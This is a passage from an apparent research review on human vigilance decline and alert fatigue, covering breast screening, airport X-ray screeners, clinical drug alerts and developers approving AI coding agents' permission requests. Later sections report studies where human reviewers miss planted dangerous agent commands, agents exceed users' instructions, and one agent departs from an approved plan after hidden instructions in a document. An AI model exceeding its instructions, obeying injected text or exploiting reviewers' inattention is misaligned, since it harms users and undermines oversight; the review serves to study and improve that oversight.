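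Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read them in the same order. A further analysis suggested that there had been little decline to correct, since the odds that a single reader would detect a cancer were almost the same at the fortieth case as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). But the recall rate, the share of women whom the reader asks to come back for more tests, dropped from 6.4% at the first position in the batch to 4.6% at the fortieth.

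A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial did not record readers' breaks, working hours or fatigue. In a 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore reanalysed the same data, using time stamps to join batches that a reader had completed without pausing for 20 minutes or more. The resulting runs covered up to 200 women, or roughly two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds each. They again found no significant fall in detection. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the fortieth woman and 3.24% by the two-hundredth. The starting figure is lower than in the original report, probably because the new analysis leaves out the first case of each run and adjusts for the women's age and screening history. Readers also sped up, from 73.7 seconds per woman at the start to 55.1 seconds at the end.

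The finding of "no significant fall" does not rule out a substantial one. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 for every five extra women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to an estimated fall in the odds of about 8%, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists did report a decline. Over the first 100 cases of a batch, false positive recalls fell by 19% and cancers detected fell by about 5%. The English estimate, compounded over the same 100 cases, is a fall of about 4%. The two studies reached opposite conclusions from similar figures. The Norwegian study could not rule out that radiologists had set difficult cases aside for later, while the English study checked for such effects by comparing batches read forwards and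 backwards. The most cautious reading of both is that, over an hour or two, cancer detection falls very little, if at all, while unnecessary recalls fall much more.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with the two thresholds from research on rare targets. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and want more evidence before recalling a woman, while d′ stays roughly constant. In England, the women no longer recalled were mostly those with minimal signs of cancer, because readers there already recall on slight suspicion. A reviewer who starts out reluctant to reject AI recommendations makes fewer rejections on slight suspicion, so the same shift could lead them to miss real errors.

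A break partly reverses the fall in recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day and about 4.7% just after a break of 20 minutes or more during the day. A woman whose mammograms are read first after a break is about 40% more likely to be recalled than an otherwise identical woman whose mammograms are read two-hundredth.

None of this involved AI. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which resembles checking a recommendation. However, both analyses of position used only the first reader's decisions.

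### Airport screeners and the 20-minute limit

European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a 10-minute break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested whether screeners need the limit. She thinks the rule is probably based on laboratory vigilance research, citing a conversation with an airport security expert.

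In her laboratory study, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for 60 minutes in each of two sessions some weeks apart. One group had a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Threats appeared in half of the images in one session and in one image in eight in the other. Sensitivity didn't decline in either group. It rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, which may have been a warm-up effect. Breaks had no effect on detection, though screeners without breaks reported more distress.

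The criterion did shift, in a direction that depended on how common threats were. After the first 20 minutes, false alarms increased when half the bags contained a threat and decreased when one in eight did. Tiredness alone is unlikely to cause shifts in opposite directions, so at least some of the apparent effect of time comes from people learning how often to expect a threat. They had been told the proportion in advance but apparently had to experience it before they adjusted.

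Missed threats in the one-hour laboratory test posed no security risk, so Buser followed it with a four-month study at an international airport. One group of screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while a control group kept to the usual 20 minutes. The study measured hit rates with the airport's threat image projection software, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into real X-ray images. The longer sessions included about 250,000 images and over 6,000 inserted threats.

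The hit rate fell with time only when screeners were getting through many images per minute. At a low or average pace it held steady. Screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster as a session went on, whatever the pace. (Buser's summary prints the interaction between time and pace with a positive sign, which taken literally would reverse the finding. Her text describes a fall under high load throughout, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

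The screeners rarely worked the full hour. They stopped after 35 minutes on average, and said afterwards that the work became hard at about 39 minutes and that the ideal length was about 32. The study therefore shows that people who may stop when they feel tired don't get much worse before they stop. It is weaker evidence about people who have to continue, and the laboratory results over a full hour are a better guide for them.

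Meuter and Lacherez (2016), whose work Buser describes, had found much the same at another airport. Over sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate on inserted threats fell by two percentage points, but only when screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute. They had no false alarm rates, so they couldn't tell whether screeners had become less able to spot threats or only more reluctant to report them. Both field studies favour depletion over underload as the explanation, because performance declined only among the busiest screeners.

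Some other kinds of inspection have shown clearer declines. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007) reviews several studies. Inspectors of chicken carcasses improved during a warm-up period, then slowly got worse for over an hour and ended below their starting level. Trained inspectors using fluorescent dye to find flaws detected fewer flaws and raised fewer false alarms as time went on, but in a laboratory version of the job only the false alarms fell. Inspectors who tested parts with electric currents did no worse in 90-minute periods than in 30-minute ones. These results are too mixed to give a single safe session length, and the 20-minute limit looks more like a precaution than a measured threshold.

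### Is the decline unavoidable?

Sharpe and Tyndall think that no arrangement of work can keep people fully vigilant, whatever their training or motivation. They point out that perception grows sharper and duller several times a second, and that the brain networks that support concentration alternate with one that is active in mind-wandering. That network appears to serve memory and other needs, so the brain can't just switch it off. Microsleeps and lapses become more frequent the longer a task lasts, even during normal wakefulness. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can concentrate for longer than most people, but close study shows that their attention fluctuates too. Within 10 minutes, trained lifeguards get worse at noticing a drowning swimmer, even though they have every reason to concentrate. Sharpe and Tyndall conclude that employers should design work around this limit instead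 of trying to overcome it with training or willpower.

Perfect vigilance is probably impossible, but that doesn't mean attention declines over time. Attention that pulses several times a second does so from the first minute, which limits how good a reviewer can be without making them worse as the hour goes on. A half-second dip also matters little when the image stays on the screen for half a minute. The lifeguards, like Mackworth's subjects, watch a changing scene for something that may soon be gone. Detection held up far better among the mammography readers and airport screeners. Their attention must have lapsed at times, but they had a still image and some control over their pace, so they could look again.

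Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are more cautious in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, calling the existence of hard limits an open question and accepting that laboratory findings do not always carry over to real work. But they also cite a review of occupational studies that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes, with effect sizes (partial eta squared) often above 0.70, and conclude that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. This reads too much into the statistic, because partial eta squared excludes variation due to other factors, usually including differences between people. A small drop can therefore produce a very high value if nearly everyone shows it. In Buser's airport data, time on task, pace, date and time of day together explained 1.8% of the variation in hit rates, while differences between individual screeners explained 9.9%.

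Sharpe and colleagues make a more plausible argument about AI, though they offer no measurements of AI-assisted reviewers to support it. They write that AI-assisted radiology, algorithmic triage and automated anomaly detection turn the human job from active detection into passive oversight of the system's output. That would move reviewers away from the conditions in which professionals kept performing well and towards those of the clock test. How far it moves them depends on how the job is designed. A radiologist who must open every scan and record a decision is still searching, but someone who waits for the software to raise an exception, or who can approve a whole page of recommendations with one click, is much closer to watching a dial.

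### Long shifts and nights

Ghylin and colleagues analysed data from 66 airline security screeners who searched simulated X-ray images without breaks for four hours or until they had done 1,000 images. Hits and false alarms both fell, while measured sensitivity did not change. False alarms were already lower in the second hour, but hits were not reliably lower than at the start until the third. The screeners also spent less of their time actively searching each image. The size of the drop is unknown because the researchers multiplied the published rates by an undisclosed constant for security reasons.

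Reviewers' readiness to object therefore seems to keep declining for hours, and eventually they make fewer correct detections too. The mammography data also fit this decline, since breaks within a working day did not fully restore recalls to their early-morning level. The data show no matching drop in cancer detection. In the CO-OPS trial, the detection rate was 0.85% when both readers took a batch as their first of the day, and also 0.85% when both took it later. But these rates were measured after two readings and a procedure for settling disagreements, and the readers completed a median of only two batches a day.

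The result was much worse in a less comfortable job, searching for noxious weeds from a helicopter. In one study that Ghylin and colleagues review, an expert's detection of the weeds fell by almost half from morning to afternoon. The weeds, like the double jump of the clock hand, are visible only briefly.

Findings from standard mammograms, which consist of four views, also may not apply to other kinds of scan. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that the newer three-dimensional technique produces hundreds of views and is more taxing to read, and that fatigue may affect radiologists differently depending on their experience. A head scan with many slices is closer to the newer technique.

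Daytime studies of sessions can't capture the effects of night work. Hanna and colleagues (2018), cited by Sharpe and colleagues, found that radiologists took markedly longer and were less accurate after overnight shifts. Someone at the end of a night shift has worked for many hours, been awake for even longer and is working against their body clock, so the finding can't be attributed to time on task alone. It is still a good reason to treat the end of a night shift as a period of higher risk. Poor sleep is also associated with more lapses in other jobs, including among US Navy personnel over several days at sea. In the healthcare studies reported in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) likewise found that sleep-related factors helped predict how vigilant people were.

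Breaks, the usual remedy, may also work less well at night. In one of the experiments with fluorescent dye, a three-minute break after every 20 minutes improved performance only during the day, mainly by reducing false alarms and speeding up the work.

### Months with a reliable system

Over weeks and months, what reviewers expect matters more than how tired they are. Sharpe and colleagues predict that reviewers will disengage further as AI systems become more reliable, leaving them least prepared when the system does err. Where several people oversee the same system, each may also assume that a colleague or the AI will catch the failure. Such disengagement would fit what happens to searchers when targets become rare, but it remains a prediction.

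Of these studies, Buser's four-month airport study comes closest to measuring whether attention declines. Over those months, screeners caught more of the inserted threats, sent more bags for a manual search and took longer over each image, which is the opposite of growing complacency.

It may be weak evidence about AI review, though. The screeners knew they were taking part in a study. They may have learned to recognise the software's stock of threat pictures, and the contents of passengers' bags may have changed with the season. Most importantly, they met a planted threat every so often, so they always had something to find. A reviewer whose system errs once in a thousand cases, with no planted errors, would go long stretches without finding anything. Months of repetitive work evidently don't have to dull attention, but the study didn't test what happens when people find nothing for months.

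### Breaks, rotation, session length and pace

Pace matters more than session length. In both airport field studies, the hit rate declined within a session only when screeners worked fast. A 20-minute cap on sessions therefore leaves the more important factor uncontrolled if a quota forces reviewers to decide every few seconds. The figure of 5.4 images a minute doesn't transfer to other kinds of review, since a head scan takes far longer to check than a suitcase. But organisations can use the same method by recording how fast their reviewers work and comparing hit rates in fast and slow sessions on cases where the right answer is known.

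When each case waits for a decision, 30 to 40 minutes is a sensible starting point for a session, with freedom to stop sooner. Buser suggests this range for airports, and her screeners chose to stop at about that point. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast-screening readers read several batches of up to 200 women in succession, with as few interruptions as possible. That advice suits experts who readily recall women for further tests and have a second reader behind them. A lone reviewer who already leans towards accepting AI recommendations has less protection against lapses in attention. When the reviewer monitors a live process and a sign of trouble can come and go, the laboratory results apply more directly, and the old limits of 20 to 30 minutes are still reasonable.

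The case for breaks is weaker within a single hour than over several hours. In Buser's experiment, breaks within the hour made the work less distressing but did not improve detection. Ghylin and colleagues' screeners had no breaks, and their performance declined. The researchers contrast them with inspectors who worked at their own pace for four hours, took rest breaks and showed no significant change. People are also more willing to object for a while after a break. In breast screening this leads to unnecessary recalls, but an organisation worried about missed errors might welcome it.

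A change of task may work as well as a rest. In a review of 52 studies, Prendez lists sleep, breaks and changes to the task among the measures that are easiest for workplaces to maintain, and the EU rule allows a move to another position instead of a break. Mackworth's telephone call suggests that the change needn't be restful. By extrapolation, reviewers could alternate between checking recommendations and reading some cases without the AI. At the end of a night shift, bringing in a second reviewer or delaying the decision until morning is safer than relying on a short break, at least when the decision can wait.

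The order of cases also matters, because reviewers are slowest and most suspicious at the start of a session. Suppose the software sorts head scans by estimated risk, with probable bleeds at the top. Urgent cases have to come first, but this order leaves the scans marked clear, including every bleed the software missed, until the end, when the radiologist is working fastest and needs the most evidence to call a scan abnormal. Shuffling the remaining scans after the urgent ones would at least spread the missed bleeds across the rest of the session.

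## How frequent alerts wear down attention

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention and response to alerts after they receive many, most of them unhelpful. It differs from the vigilance decrement because even a rested reviewer may close a familiar warning unread at the start of the day. Most of the clinical measurements come from hospital software that applies fixed rules to prescriptions and patient records, so they apply to AI recommendations only by analogy. In 2026, developers and researchers also published figures on AI agents that ask a person's permission before they act.

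### From interruption to habit

Suppose a doctor renews a prescription and the software opens a box warning that two of the patient's drugs interact. The doctor reads it, remembers that the patient has taken both for years without trouble, and closes the box. The same warning appears at the next renewal, and again for the next patient on those two drugs. After a few dozen of these, the doctor closes the box without reading it, even when it warns of a dangerous combination, because that warning looks much the same.

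People are more likely to dismiss an alert that interrupts another task. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had usually opened it to do something else.

Clinicians who dismiss an alert once tend to dismiss it again. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. If a clinician dismissed a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, the chance that they would dismiss a repeat that year was 87.9%, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted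 it the first time. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Habit could explain this pattern, but so could a good reason for the first dismissal that still applied the next time, such as a patient not wanting the vaccine.

When an AI agent asks for permission, the habitual click is "approve". A programmer who approves a dangerous command this way makes a commission error, which is the opposite mistake to that of a doctor who dismisses a true alert and so rejects a correct recommendation. Both have stopped reading and chosen whichever button lets them get on with their work.

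### Workload, repetition and false alerts

People confuse three causes of alert fatigue. The first is a heavy workload, which leaves the reviewer no time to read each alert. The second is repetition, where an alert loses its effect because the reviewer has seen it so often, even if it is usually right. The third is a high share of false alerts, from which the reviewer learns that alerts are seldom worth reading. More staff would help with the first, a new design with the second and more accurate alerts with the third.

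Ancker and colleagues tried to separate these causes using data on about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them.

Clinicians who saw more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, about the same as the 21.7% accepted by those who saw fewer. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). A clinic therefore could not expect to reduce dismissals by shortening its patient list.

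Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in a clinician's share of repeated reminders. The researchers could not check a million alerts for accuracy, so they counted an alert as probably uninformative if it had already appeared for the same patient in the same year. The result therefore bears mainly on the third cause rather than on repetition itself, and only to the extent that repeats are a good measure of unhelpful alerts.

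The researchers also tested the effect of repetition by following six new reminders to see whether clinicians responded well at first and then lost interest. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out an effect, and the clinicians already received thousands of others a year, so they may have been tired of reminders before the new ones arrived.

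Other studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial by Embi and Leonard (2012) of alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Research on computer security warnings, as summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also shows that repeated exposure can reduce attention through habituation, the fading of a response to something seen many times.

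The New York results come from comparing clinicians, so differences between their patients could explain part of the results. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder was less urgent. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which goes against any simple rule that more alerts mean less attention. But a trial of public health messages, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, likewise found that volume mattered. With each additional message per week, the odds that recipients could recall what a message was about fell by 41%.

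*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients on the ward, found 48 studies that looked at alerting, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff faced with many false alerts sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off. The number of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it does show that the problem extends beyond prescribing software.

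AI may add to the workload by making material faster to produce than to check. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe reviewers who need hours to correct a 50-page report that a colleague generated in 15 to 30 minutes. This is an opinion article without measurements, but organisations could easily check the claim against their own timesheets.

### Why ignoring most alerts can be reasonable

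Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are faulty, and an alarm catches 90% of the faulty items but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Alarm flags it | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items (100) | 90 true alerts | 10 missed faults |
| Sound items (9,900) | 495 false alerts | 9,405 correctly passed |

The alarm flags 585 items, and 495 of those alerts, or about 85%, are false. As with the rejections in the first worked example, most alerts are false because sound items far outnumber faulty ones, here by 99 to 1.

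A reviewer has to check 6.5 alerts, on average, to find one fault. If each check takes two minutes, that is 13 minutes per fault and almost 20 hours for the whole batch. Thirteen minutes is well worth spending to catch a missed brain bleed, but if the fault is a duplicate invoice for £3, it is sensible to ignore the alerts. When the person checking isn't the one who suffers from a missed fault, the two may disagree about whether checking is worthwhile.

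How a reviewer reads the alerts makes a large difference. The next table uses the earlier formula for a reviewer who makes as few mistakes as possible, but here the reviewer is looking for true alerts. There are 5.5 false alerts for every true one, so the best threshold is ln(5.5)/d′.

| What the reviewer does | True alerts acted on (of 90) | False alerts acted on (of 495) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
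| Dismisses everything unread | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Acts on 15% at random | 14 | 76 | 152 |
| Glances at each one (d′ = 1) | 10 | 7 | 87 |
| Reads each one carefully (d′ = 2.5) | 64 | 13 | 39 |

A reviewer who only has time to glance at each alert makes 87 mistakes, and one who dismisses every alert unread makes 90. A busy reviewer who stops glancing therefore loses very little by their own reckoning. But 80 or more of the 90 real faults that the alarm flagged are then dismissed, in addition to the 10 it missed.

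Giving misses more weight changes the result, as it did for rare errors. If missing a fault is 5.5 times as bad as acting on a false alert, the reviewer who glances should act on about 215 alerts, of which about 62 are true and 153 are false. Reviewers who ignore most alerts may therefore be reasoning correctly but giving too little weight to misses.

The second row of the table is also plausible. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as responding proves useful, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. In its pure form, this policy produces the most total mistakes of any in the table, although it catches a few faults.

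### What an override rate shows

The usual measure of alert fatigue in hospitals is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), cited by Ancker and colleagues, reviewed drug safety alerts and found override rates between 49% and 96%. Clinicians in New York overrode even more, accepting fewer than 1% of drug alerts overall.

These figures don't measure fatigue. In the example above, a flawless reviewer would dismiss all 495 false alerts and no true ones, which is an override rate of 85%. A reviewer who acted on a random 15% of alerts would have the same override rate but would dismiss about 76 of the 90 true ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone who knows the cases has to judge which dismissals were appropriate.

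Ancker and colleagues didn't judge whether each override was appropriate, so they can't say how many of the dismissed alerts should have changed a prescription. They point out that many overrides are appropriate because the clinician knows something that isn't in the record. Fatigue also isn't always the reason for a low response. One clinician in the hospital interviews said that the alerts in their system were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

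Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Miller and colleagues (2011) in which expert reviewers went through patients' charts to identify drug interaction alerts that clinicians had wrongly dismissed. The only factor associated with these dismissals was the number of noncritical alerts that had appeared at the same time. Although this is only an association, it is better evidence of harm than any override rate because it links unimportant alerts to the dismissal of important ones.

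The van der Sijs review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode. Hospitals with more alerts may also have had different kinds of alerts and different rules for showing them, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the New York results. A manager can learn very little from comparing override rates between hospitals without knowing how many of their alerts were false.

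### Approval requests from AI agents

AI coding agents write and run software for a user, and many ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The user sees the command and approves or rejects it. A long session can produce hundreds of these requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Users of Anthropic's agent Claude Code accepted 93% of its requests for approval according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic presents both figures as signs that people approve out of habit, and it used them to argue for having a second AI model check most actions so that the user doesn't have to.

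An approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how carefully people are reading. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of requests, so a 97% approval rate is compatible with anything from careful reading to none. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, against 3% of individual requests. This shows that the same users do object when asked about something they care to read, but a plan contains far more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't show that they should reject more requests.

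The 97% also leaves out requests that users have arranged not to see. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users may also supervise an agent in other ways. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users pushed back against the agent's work after about 46% of turns, mostly by asking for corrections once it had finished.

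Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. This was most common when the agent asked to use the internet or outside services (36%) and least common when it asked to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

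Developers who read the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Self-reports probably understate the problem. Nearly half of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they read requests carefully, but people are poor judges of their own checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure.

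### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also tested directly whether people catch dangerous commands, which an approval rate alone can't show. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran.

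The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). They caught it about 17% of the time when it came early in the session and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. The AI classifier behind the new mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% fits alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic also doesn't report how the command's position was chosen. Time on the task rose with the number of requests, so an ordinary decline in vigilance could account for some of the drop.

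Even early in a session, before many requests had piled up, testers let through about 83% of dangerous commands. This figure is more informative than the later drop, because fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of it. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, not expected anything dangerous, not understood the command, or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers wrongly rejected harmless requests, so their d′ can't be calculated.

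The wording of requests is a plausible cause of reviewers' mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the user saw a request that didn't usefully explain what would happen, such as a command to run a script whose contents weren't shown. Reviewers who can't tell from a request whether it is safe will make mistakes even when they aren't fatigued.

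### Removing alerts and letting software screen them

Removing low-value alerts is the most popular remedy, but a before-and-after study by Simpao and colleagues (2014), cited by Ancker and colleagues, found a modest improvement. Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital turned off irrelevant drug interaction alerts.

That fall could have happened even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. Suppose they dismiss 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always dismissed. They now dismiss 430 of the remaining 500, so their dismissal rate falls from 93% to 86%. The change still benefits them by sparing them 500 interruptions. To show that they also became more attentive, the hospital would have to find that they accepted more of the alerts it kept.

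*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) made such a comparison with an AI agent. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

| How permission worked | Average requests shown | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
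| The participant decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model let eight routine actions through | 10.0 | 54% |
| The participant set standing rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% |

Participants were no more careful when the model screened out almost half of the requests. Seven of the ten remaining requests were for things the user had not asked for, and participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% when they saw all 18 requests. Standing rules had a worse result, because participants mostly chose "ask me" as their rule and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Yan assigned the last recruits directly to the standing-rules group instead of at random, which weakens that comparison.

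Yan's session required only about two minutes of decisions, so there was hardly any fatigue to relieve. Cutting alerts might still help someone who handles hundreds a day, but the results suggest that people won't automatically give each alert more attention when there are fewer of them.

Raising an alarm's threshold reduces false alerts but also makes the alarm miss more faults. If the alarm in the example follows the signal detection model, cutting its false alerts from 495 to 99 also cuts its true alerts from 90 to about 73. Reviewers then act on more true alerts in total only if the share they act on rises by about a quarter, for instance from 50% to 63%. Improving the alarm's ability to distinguish faults from sound items avoids this trade-off.

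The other option is to hand routine checking entirely to a software classifier. This produced the largest improvement anyone has reported, at 89% against 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were obviously dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic warns against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

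### Changing what the alert shows and what dismissing it costs

Better information measurably changes what people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. A conventional request briefly described the next step. The fullest version quoted the user's original instruction, listed what the agent had done so far, and stated what the pending action would do, for example that a file about to go to an auditor contained data the user had said not to send.

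Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the conventional version and 24.2% with the fullest one. They also rejected more legitimate requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%. They were readier to object with the fullest version (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.19), but they were also better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones (d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77). Merely warning them to be careful might not improve d′. Most of the gain came from adding information. Organising the same facts around their consequences instead of chronologically may have helped further, but the difference was uncertain.

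With full information, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and volunteers rated the work as much more demanding. Twelve requests at that pace are no burden, but 200 would take almost two hours, and users would soon go back to clicking without reading. Full information therefore suits a few consequential requests, which is a reason to rank requests by severity first.

None of these studies measured severity ranking by itself, but some findings hint that it could work. Miller and colleagues' finding about noncritical alerts suggests separating them from critical ones. People also seem willing to vary their effort, since 76.6% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative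 review, reports that single hospitals have found tiered alerts feasible, but that isn't evidence that clinicians missed fewer dangers.

Asking reviewers to approve a whole plan is another way to save their attention for important decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce approval fatigue, and Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But an agent can depart from an approved plan halfway through, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' scenarios because of hidden instructions in a document.

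Varying an alert's appearance should help if repetition is what dulls attention, but do little if the alerts are mostly false. Ancker and colleagues make this argument, and their own data gave them no reason to recommend varying the appearance. If an alert is false 85% of the time, changing its colour doesn't make it more worth reading. This change makes most sense for an alert that is usually right but that people have stopped noticing.

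Requiring a reason for each dismissal makes dismissing an alert take more effort. The same narrative review also lists this as feasible at single hospitals. As with the typed corrections in Beck and colleagues' study, the requirement probably shifts the criterion, so clinicians would probably accept more true alerts and more false ones. For an agent's requests, the requirement has to apply to approvals instead, because having to justify rejections would push reviewers further towards approving. If the reasons come from a standard menu, people can fall into the habit of choosing the first option every time.

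Software could also learn which alerts a person always dismisses and hide them. This is risky if the person is already tired of alerts, because the software would learn to hide even the alerts they were wrong to dismiss. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers of AI agents not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

### Training when the alerts stay the same

None of these studies trained reviewers while leaving the alerts unchanged, so we don't know whether training alone reduces alert fatigue. Telling people about the danger may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after allowing for how often and how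 long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did. These results give no sign that knowing about the danger makes people more careful, although a survey can't show that it causes carelessness.

A more useful aim for training may be to improve what reviewers notice at a glance. Training can't change the fact that 85% of the alerts are false, so each minute of checking would still turn up few true ones. But if practice raised the d′ of a quick look from 1 to 1.5, the reviewer in the example would act on about 31 true alerts instead of 10, without spending any more time. Reviewers would need to learn which two or three details separate a true alert from a false one, such as where a file is being sent or whether a drug is new to the patient.

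Wu and colleagues report that developers who routinely inspected a line-by-line comparison of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. These developers may have been more careful to begin with, but having something specific to look at could also have helped. Researchers could test this by teaching half of the reviewers what to look for, giving everyone the same alerts, and counting how many true alerts each group acts on.

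Until someone runs such a trial, an organisation whose alerts are mostly false should fix them before paying for training, because reviewers taught to read alerts carefully would still be rewarded hundreds of times a day for not reading them.

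## What instruction, warnings and checking routines achieve

Instruction sometimes reduces the number of wrong recommendations that reviewers follow, but physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong advice. Warnings have worked in some experiments and failed in others. Telling reviewers where a system tends to err should help more. So should routines that make them form their own view, but these routines take time and can lead people to reject good advice.

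Parasuraman and Manzey claimed in 2010, before today's AI systems existed, that training and instruction cannot prevent automation bias. This could mean that instruction never removes the bias completely, or that it makes no difference at all. Later experiments fit the first reading better. The experiments described below all used real or simulated AI advice, but most participants were students or online workers rather than professionals doing their own jobs.

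### General lessons on AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The entry rules also required hands-on practice, according to the FindATrial registry page *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

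The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Other physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were marking.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
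| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

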